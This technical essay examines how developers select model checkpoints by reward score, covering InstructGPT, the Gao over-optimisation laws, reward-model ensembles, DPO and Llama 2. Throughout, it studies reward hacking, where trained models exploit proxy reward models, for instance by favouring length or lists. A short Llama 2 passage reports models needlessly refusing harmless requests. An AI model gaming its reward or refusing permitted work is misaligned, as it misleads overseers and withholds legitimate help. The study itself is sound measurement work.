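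The prefix was text placed before each user's prompt to get plain GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, who co-wrote the paper, held a contest to choose it. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prefixes. Almeida won with the prefix that had the highest reward score on the validation prompts.

The researchers started reinforcement learning from separately trained models, not from the SFT models they had selected by reward score. They trained these starting models for two epochs, mixed in 10% pretraining text, and picked learning rates that gave low validation loss on both the example answers and the pretraining text. They considered loss a poorer guide than reward score, but they wanted these models to keep abilities learned in pretraining, which a reward score for answers to customers' prompts would not necessarily measure. They found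 that the finished models were not very sensitive to how they had prepared the starting models.

### Reward score against validation loss

Ouyang and colleagues say reward score was "more predictive of human preference results compared to validation loss". They give no figures to support this, such as a correlation for either measure or a table comparing the loss, reward score and human rating of the same checkpoints. The closest they come to evidence is observing that reward scores and human ratings both rose after the first epoch while the loss got worse. That is a good reason to distrust the loss, but it doesn't show that choosing by reward score finds the best epoch.

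Later work measured how badly validation loss can fail as a guide to choosing checkpoints. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) describes fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on 4,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest after epoch 2, at 1.18, and had risen to 2.19 by epoch 11. The researchers still chose epoch 11 because it had the highest win rate on held-out instructions after correcting for answer length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark judged by a language model, the epoch-11 checkpoint won 29.77% of comparisons, while the epoch-2 checkpoint won 16.5%.

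The same thing happens when models are trained on multi-step tasks. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest success rate always came from epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. The researchers measured these gaps on the same questions they had used to pick the best checkpoint, so selection bias probably accounts for part of them.

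Neither experiment tested a reward model. One selected by win rate and the other by task success, so they are better evidence for judging a model by the answers it generates than for judging it by reward score in particular. Nakano and colleagues came closer in the WebGPT project, where they trained a separate reward model for validation and compared its predictions with human preferences for best-of-n sampling from the supervised model. They found the predictions good for up to 64 samples per question, but considered the reward model less dependable when reinforcement learning had optimised the answers against a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used reward score to choose among SFT checkpoints and human ratings to choose among models trained by reinforcement learning. If the WebGPT findings also hold for InstructGPT, the first choice was reasonable and the second was safer than relying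 on reward score.

A selection rule can also beat validation loss yet barely improve on keeping the last checkpoint. In the mathematics experiments of Chang and colleagues, choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by validation loss, but gained only 0.01 percentage points over keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). In a related test, they selected the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other. These experiments measured correctness after training on small datasets, and preference may behave differently. But Ouyang and colleagues report no comparison between their selected SFT models and the last checkpoints from 16 epochs of training, so the benefit of their selection over that simpler rule is unknown.

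### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

The researchers trained InstructGPT to score well on the same reward model that they used to choose the baselines, so a final comparison by reward score would have been uninformative. They used human raters instead, which meant the reward model could affect the result only through the choice of baselines.

If the reward model misjudged the FLAN checkpoints, InstructGPT was compared with a weaker FLAN model than it should have been, which would favour InstructGPT. The reward model was trained mostly on answers by SFT models, so it may well have been less reliable on answers in the style of FLAN or T0. InstructGPT avoided this problem because the researchers picked its final checkpoints by human ratings, which are much closer to the final test. They don't specify which prompts they used for those ratings. If the prompts overlapped with the test set,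 InstructGPT's results would also contain some selection bias.

Choosing checkpoints by reward score probably did little harm to the FLAN and T0 baselines, though. The usual alternative, validation loss on the FLAN and T0 data, would have measured how well the models imitated the answers in those datasets, which is further from what labellers wanted than the reward score is. The candidate checkpoints were also trained on the same data, so the reward model's errors would have been similar for all of them and mostly cancelled out when they were compared.

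The size of the result matters too. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Suppose the researchers had rejected a FLAN checkpoint that people would have preferred to the chosen one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, InstructGPT would still have beaten it about 70% of the time. For a draw, the rejected checkpoint would have had to beat the chosen one in 78% of comparisons, which is hard to believe of two checkpoints on a plateau. (The formula is only a rough guide here. From each model's win rate against the largest SFT model, it predicts that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time.)

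The SFT model provides another check, because the researchers used the reward model to select it but not to train it. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%, so both baselines were well behind even a model trained without reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data. Classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The SFT model had the advantage of training on prompts like those in the test.

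The comparison with prompted GPT-3 is less reliable. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with Almeida's winning prefix only 71% of the time, so the prefix made a large difference. The researchers chose it from only four prefixes, which took two hours' work to produce. Different prefixes can also lead to different styles of answer, which makes the reward model's errors less likely to cancel. If a better prefix would have beaten Almeida's 60% of the time, InstructGPT would still have won against it, but only about 62% of the time.

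### Human raters as a safeguard

Ouyang and colleagues based their main claims on people's judgements of answers to new prompts. They split the prompts by customer, so no customer in the test set had prompts in the training data. The test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer, and covered a much wider range of customers than the large validation sets. A baseline that had scored well by luck on the validation prompts would not have had that advantage on the test set.

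They also checked whether the results depended on the labellers who had supplied the training data. A separate group, who had produced none of that data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. To test the reward model, they split the original labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted the preferences of labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. (An appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) Training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve.

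The small drop suggests that the reward model had learned preferences the labellers shared, at least within this pool. But the new labellers came from the same two contracting firms as the old ones, and none of them had written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. If true quality means what the customers prefer, these checks measure it only indirectly.

The researchers also changed their instructions to labellers. They asked them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since this was what the researchers "really care about". The reward model had therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in the evaluation. This makes the human evaluation a stricter check on InstructGPT, which was trained towards the earlier standard. It also means that choosing baselines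 by reward score may have favoured helpfulness when a more truthful checkpoint or prefix would have done better with the final raters.

Human evaluation of the selected models cannot reveal a mistake of this kind. It gives a sound estimate of how good the chosen FLAN checkpoint is, but people might have liked the checkpoint at 400,000 examples just as much or more. The same applies to the rejected SFT checkpoints and the three losing prefixes. The winner could do well whether the reward model ranks candidates well or picks almost at random from a set of good ones. To tell which is true, people have to rate some of the rejected versions too. A second reward model, which Meta later used with Llama 2, is a cheaper but weaker check.

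Testing the claim about validation loss would have taken few extra ratings. The FLAN result's margin of error of 4 points corresponds to about 400 independent comparisons. A further 400, comparing the final SFT model with the checkpoint that had the lowest validation loss, would have been enough to detect a 60% preference for either one. Distinguishing the final SFT model from its closest alternatives would have taken thousands.

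## Gao, Schulman and Hilton: experiments in which the true score is known

Nobody knows how well reward scores ranked the InstructGPT baselines, because checking would have taken thousands more human ratings. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, avoided the need for human ratings by treating the scores of one large reward model, the gold reward model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, then optimised language models against these proxies. This let them compute the true score at every stage and see where it stopped rising with the proxy score.

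### The gold reward model and its proxies

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers made training data for the proxies by having a language model write pairs of answers and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% to measure validation loss. The models they optimised had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters and had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

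They optimised these models by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which in most runs had no KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers set the starting model's average score to 0, so the scores below are gains over that model.

The paper gives an example of this with a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters. With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100 samples it was a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34), and with 30,000 it was a pothole (proxy score 0.95, gold score 0.55). The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, so the gold scores, which these experiments treat as the truth, also contain errors.

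The experiments treat the gold model's score as the true score, so they count its errors as correct and cannot show how far its scores differ from what people want. Its labels are also less noisy than human ones, because it always scores the same answer higher in a given comparison, whereas human labellers often disagree.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far each model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

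$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n sampling and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they erode. The researchers fitted these values separately for each method. They are not the extrapolation strength $\alpha$ and penalty weight $\beta$ of earlier sections. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then tested it with up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 samples is a real prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

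For best-of-n, the divergence follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that score below a given answer. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

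because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$. This assumes that the model never gives the same answer twice. If it always gave the same answer, picking the best of 1,000 copies would change nothing, yet the formula gives 5.9. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound. The gap should be small for long answers, which rarely repeat.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its formula is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

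$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true score under best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$. This is a divergence of 4, or about 148 samples per prompt.

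| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With best-of-n sampling, 16 samples give 90% of the best possible gain, and 60,000 samples give only slightly more than four do. The best-of-n gain disappears at twice its peak distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at $e$ (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

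Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, and it over-optimised more slowly per unit of divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised, although it worked well within one method.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores before the decline. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.90, at a distance of 4.5. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.15 raises the peak to 1.55 and moves it to a distance of 10.3.

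More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data repeatedly helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

The 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

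At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds, comparing runs with different penalties by proxy score is risky, because a penalised run can have a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one at the same divergence without having a higher gold score.

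They also calculated, but did not test, the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ throughout. Adding up the stages gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

so retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four.

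### A law for the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

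The argument treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random collection. It assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the best of $m$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about any others. If a share $p$ of answers suits the prompt, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, however the developer uses the data. The divergence $K$ also limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the lower of the two limits applies.

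To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

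The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin for the two larger proxies, which the researchers tested mostly with clean labels. Real gold scores also weren't normally distributed for the four prompts they examined.

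They suggest setting the allowed divergence near $\log(pM)$. Ten times as much data then raises the limit by only 2.3 units, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many samples per prompt. The advice is hard to apply exactly because $p$ is a theoretical quantity that developers don't normally measure. The law describes only the height of the peak, so it adds to Gao and colleagues' formulas but doesn't replace their account of the decline. It was tested with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting sampled answers, but neither test involved training a language model against the proxy.

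### Which checkpoint the proxy score favours

Without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in Gao and colleagues' experiments. That makes $d$ grow roughly in proportion to the steps, so checkpoints saved at regular intervals are about evenly spaced in $d$. The researchers found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, but these eventually rose in something close to a straight line. Suppose the proxy score rises by 0.6 per unit of $d$, and the gold score follows the formula for reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$:

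| Checkpoint | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 0.54 |

A developer who chose by gold score would keep checkpoint 3, but one who chose by proxy score would keep checkpoint 6, which is worse than checkpoint 1. As long as the proxy score keeps rising, choosing by it always selects the latest checkpoint, so scoring the checkpoints has no advantage over keeping the last one.

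If the proxy's errors were independent of quality, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

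A newer experiment shows how much worse the last checkpoint can be than an earlier one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using judge models that pick the better of two stories. "Answer-only" judges gave just a verdict, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model and rated each model's stories every 10 training steps.

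In one run with a thinking judge, the gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points, which are calculated from wins and losses, and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the best snapshot would beat the last one about 85% of the time. Across eight pairs of matched runs, the rating fell from peak to end by an average of 130 points with thinking judges and 60 with answer-only judges, so the best snapshot would beat the last about 68% and 59% of the time, respectively.

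Selection bias probably makes these losses look somewhat too large, because Raychev and colleagues picked each peak from about 47 snapshots with the same gold judge that measured the loss. The gold judge may also miss faults such as repetition across stories, because it compares only two stories at a time. At the peak of one answer-only run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, which a reader who saw several of them would notice at once.

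### Choosing among a few finished models

Measured by KL divergence, version selection is a much weaker search than training or large best-of-n. If the answers of five finished models are pooled, no model gives any particular answer more than five times as often as the pool does, so the KL divergence between the chosen model and the pool is at most $\log 5 = 1.6$. It reaches that limit only if no two models ever give the same answer. Neighbouring checkpoints give most answers with similar probabilities, so choosing between them produces a far smaller divergence.

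The choice can still go badly wrong if the candidates already come from a strong search. The table of checkpoints has only six candidates, and the rule still leads to the worst one. The search there was training, which moved each later checkpoint further in the direction where the proxy errs. Runs with progressively weaker KL penalties can form the same kind of series, as can blends of increasing strength. In each case, the developer is choosing a point on the gold-score curve, and a handful of candidates is enough to include some past the peak, where the gold score is falling.

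SFT checkpoints that never trained against a reward model are safer to choose among, because nothing has pushed them towards its errors. For preference-trained models, selecting with a separate reward model, as Zheng and colleagues did, helps only as far as it makes different mistakes from the one used in training. (Another approach, covered later, is to look for signs that training should stop.)

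### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should be safer than trusting one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a gold-model experiment built from open models. They trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of one answer:

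$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, while four give another answer 1.5 and the fifth gives it 6. The second answer scores higher under the mean rule, by 2.4 to 2, but lower under the worst-case rule, by 1.5 to 2. It also scores lower under the variance-penalised rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, which cuts its score to 0.78.

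Coste and colleagues ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25% flipped, to imitate disagreement between human labellers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no over-optimisation in either condition, but the mean rule over-optimised with noisy labels. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with optimising a single proxy.

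The matching win rates are less impressive than the 75% figure. With noisy labels and the mid-sized proxies, answers chosen by an ensemble beat those chosen by a single proxy only 58% of the time, and the three rules' win rates were within half a percentage point of one another.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single proxy, this took a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Most of the benefit came from the first four models in the ensemble.

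The experiments are also relevant to choosing a reward model. Of the five proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses were. Raychev and colleagues found something similar in training. Their thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than their answer-only judges did, but training with the answer-only judges produced the higher-rated model in seven of eight matched settings. The gold judge's preferences may partly explain this, since it was also an answer-only model. A different judge preferred the answer-only runs' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the question.

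Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion about ensembles. At each of three sizes, they pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, and made five reward models from each copy. On held-out data from the same source, the reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation produced.

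The researchers had each of the largest of these reward models, which have 3 billion parameters, pick the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts. The picks beat a single summary by 2.21 points on the picking model's own scores, by 1.96 points on the scores of other reward models built on the same pretrained copy, and by 1.68 points on the scores of those built on different copies. Checking with models that shared the picker's pretraining therefore exposed 11% of the gain as specific to the picker, compared with 24% for models that didn't share it. This evidence suggests that developers who use a second reward model to check version selection should choose one with a different base model.

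Ensembles showed the same pattern. According to a larger reward model trained on the same data, summaries picked by a single reward model beat those from the SFT model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Averaging the members' scores usually worked at least about as well as the cautious rules, unlike in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment. The label noise in that experiment was artificial, which may have produced more isolated errors for the cautious rules to catch.

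Reinforcement learning exposed errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble. About 8% of answers in the preference data were written as lists, but after Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and contained more text copied from the original, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The individual reward models all gave higher scores to these changes, so no rule for combining their scores could have caught the errors. The researchers suggest that ensembles reveal uncertainty about answers close to the line between good and bad, but that far from the training data all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

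An ensemble can therefore correct errors specific to one reward model, but not a bias that all of them learned from the same data, such as favouring longer answers. The scores also need a common zero point before a developer takes their minimum or variance, because each reward model can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this during training by penalising pairs of answers whose scores had a sum far from zero. When selecting a version, a developer can more simply cancel the constants by subtracting each reward model's score for the SFT model's answer to the same prompt.

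### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of data. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

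For all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as divergence kept growing. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the exact position of any one peak is uncertain. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well with the win rate in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these results support the rise and fall but not a particular formula for it.

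Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by pointing out that many different models can minimise DPO's loss. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each pair have shifted relative to each other. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. If the starting model gives those two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% achieve this, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, so a model can reach the lowest loss while nearly always giving an answer no labeller has seen.

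Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor how often DPO's implied reward ranked pairs correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these statistics did not help find its peak. Developers therefore have to judge the text that each checkpoint generates, for instance with a separate reward model. But earlier work cited by Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO models can keep writing longer answers after their win rate stops improving, so a reward model with length bias may keep preferring later checkpoints.

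A weaker penalty can sometimes improve the gold ratings. Raychev and colleagues used an online form of DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of answers for a judge to compare. Of the five penalty weights they tried, the smallest gave the highest gold ratings. Those runs stayed at a divergence below about 1, so they may not have reached the peak.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, but its timing is less consistent. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger and smaller models peaked at about the same divergence. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model started to decline first. With Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges, the largest model peaked first, near step 130, followed by the next largest near step 320 and the two smallest close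 to the end of training. A stopping point that worked for one model is therefore a poor guide for a model of another size.

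## Llama 2: reward scores compared across training rounds, with a second reward model as a check

In 2023 Meta turned its base model Llama 2 into a chat model, Llama 2-Chat, through several rounds of preference training. The developers had no gold reward model for detecting when a higher score no longer meant a better model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they chose between candidate versions by reward score in each round and checked that the scores still matched people's preferences.

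### Five rounds and two reward models

The team called the successive versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, they trained by rejection sampling alone, which means best-of-n sampling followed by fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers. They sampled only from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on its selected answers. They then added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced.

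New preference data arrived every week. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two different model variants, and used a four-level scale to mark how much better their choice was. The first of 14 batches had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and all 14 together had about 1.4 million. The team wanted data from the latest versions of the chat model before each new round because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the chat model writes answers unlike those in the comparisons.

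Llama 2 was trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since the two can conflict. One answer explaining how to run a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

Their loss differed slightly from the usual one:

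$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. With a margin of 1, a chosen answer that leads by 1 point costs as much as a tie does under the ordinary loss, so training pushes the scores further apart. A lead in score is then no longer the log odds of being preferred. (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, from 2024, reports that Meta later dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew.)

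The final helpfulness reward model scored the annotators' chosen answer higher in 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. This rose to 80.7% when annotators had called the chosen answer significantly better and fell to 54.7% when they were unsure or saw a negligible difference. These near-ties became much more common as the chat models improved. Some of the low accuracy on near-ties must come from the annotators, who agreed with each other less when the answers were similar.

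### Choosing a version in each round

Each round produced several candidate models, trained in different ways. To save time and money, the team first compared them by their scores from the latest reward models and had people evaluate only the major versions. Using the latest reward models made sense because they had learned from answers most like the candidates' own. But the team also used the best reward model available at the time to pick answers for rejection sampling, so the same reward model, or a similar one, probably supplied both the training signal and the selection score.

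Updating the reward model also complicates comparisons between rounds. Each new reward model has its own zero point, so V3 and V4 can be compared only if the same reward model scores both. The team's progress chart avoids this problem by showing how often each version beat OpenAI's ChatGPT according to Meta's final reward models, on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. A win rate near 50% on 584 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to track progress over several rounds but too large to separate two similar candidates.

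An average score can also hide a loss in one area. If 2% of prompts ask for a poem and each poem's score drops by one point, the average drops by only 0.02. The team found by reading RLHF-V3's answers that it was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. They had trained it only on samples from V2, and fixed the problem by bringing back the best samples from all earlier rounds.

The average also didn't reflect needless refusals. The team trained six variants with increasing amounts of safety data, and the mean helpfulness score stayed about the same. Yet the variants with more safety data more often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, even the variant with the most safety data wrongly refused only about 1 in 2,000, too few to affect the mean.

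### Testing reward scores against human ratings

To test the reward models, the team collected one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for safety, and had three annotators rate the quality of each answer on a seven-point scale. They plotted the average reward score at each level of human rating and concluded that the reward models were "well calibrated" overall. They gave no correlation coefficient, but the plots show one standard deviation around each average.

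Pairwise training does not guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, but the result suggests that Meta's scores roughly were. This supports using them to measure quality, although choosing between versions depends on much smaller differences.

Suppose a reward model's score rises by 1 point for each step on the human scale, but V4 gets a bonus of 0.2 points for its longer answers. If people rate V4 0.1 steps below V3, the reward model still scores V4 0.1 points higher. A bonus that small would hardly be visible on a plot covering six steps. To detect it, the team would have needed to plot each version separately and look for a gap between the lines.

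*CHARM* (2025) provides evidence of this kind of gap. It describes reward models that overvalue particular language models, giving them more wins than their human ratings on Chatbot Arena predict. Fein and colleagues found that scores from every reward model they tested were weakly correlated with how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models. Meta initialised its reward models from its own chat models, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that these reward models may favour Llama 2-Chat over ChatGPT. Much of that bias should cancel out when comparing two versions of Llama 2-Chat.

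*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit by Landesberg of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Landesberg found that a judge's overall correlation with human labels greatly overstated how well it could pick the best of four answers to one prompt, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts.

Anthropic had made a more direct test a year before Llama 2. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers compared snapshots of a model from different points in training. The snapshots improved, but by significantly less than their reward scores predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the held-out prompts differed from the conversations the crowdworkers actually had. A calibration test on a fixed set of answers would miss both the effect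 of this difference and any errors that appear only as training proceeds.

### What a second reward model can detect

To guard against over-optimisation, the Llama 2 team also scored their models with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open preference datasets. If training was exploiting flaws specific to Meta's reward models, the scores from those models should have kept rising while the general model's scores levelled off or fell. The team saw no such divergence.

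How reassuring this is depends on which errors the two scorers shared. Put both scores on a common scale, measure them as gains over an earlier version, and split each scorer's error into a shared part $C$ and a part of its own, $U$:

$$S^{(1)} = Q + C + U^{(1)}, \qquad S^{(2)} = Q + C + U^{(2)}$$

Subtracting one score from the other leaves $U^{(1)} - U^{(2)}$. True quality and shared error cancel, so the difference contains no information about either. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for any number of scorers, the scores alone can't separate true quality from shared error, because any amount can be moved from shared error into true quality without changing any score.

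The table shows four invented cases in which the main reward model reports a gain of 0.5.

| What happened | True gain | Shared error | Main model's own error | Second model's own error | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is better | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both models reward its longer answers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| It exploits the main model | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
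| The second model underrates it | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

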